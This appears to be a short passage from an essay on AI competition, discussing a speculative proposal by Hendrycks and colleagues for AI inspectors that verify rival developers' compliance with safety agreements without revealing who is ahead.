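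Developers might be able to keep the ranking uncertain without hiding the dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI inspectors that examine a data centre's code and report only whether it is breaking an agreement. Two rivals could then check each other's safety while learning little about who was ahead. They describe the idea as speculative, and each side would first have to trust the inspector. Each developer would also still have a good idea of its own strength, so the inspections could protect a deal from new information about a rival but could not make an already confident leader less confident.
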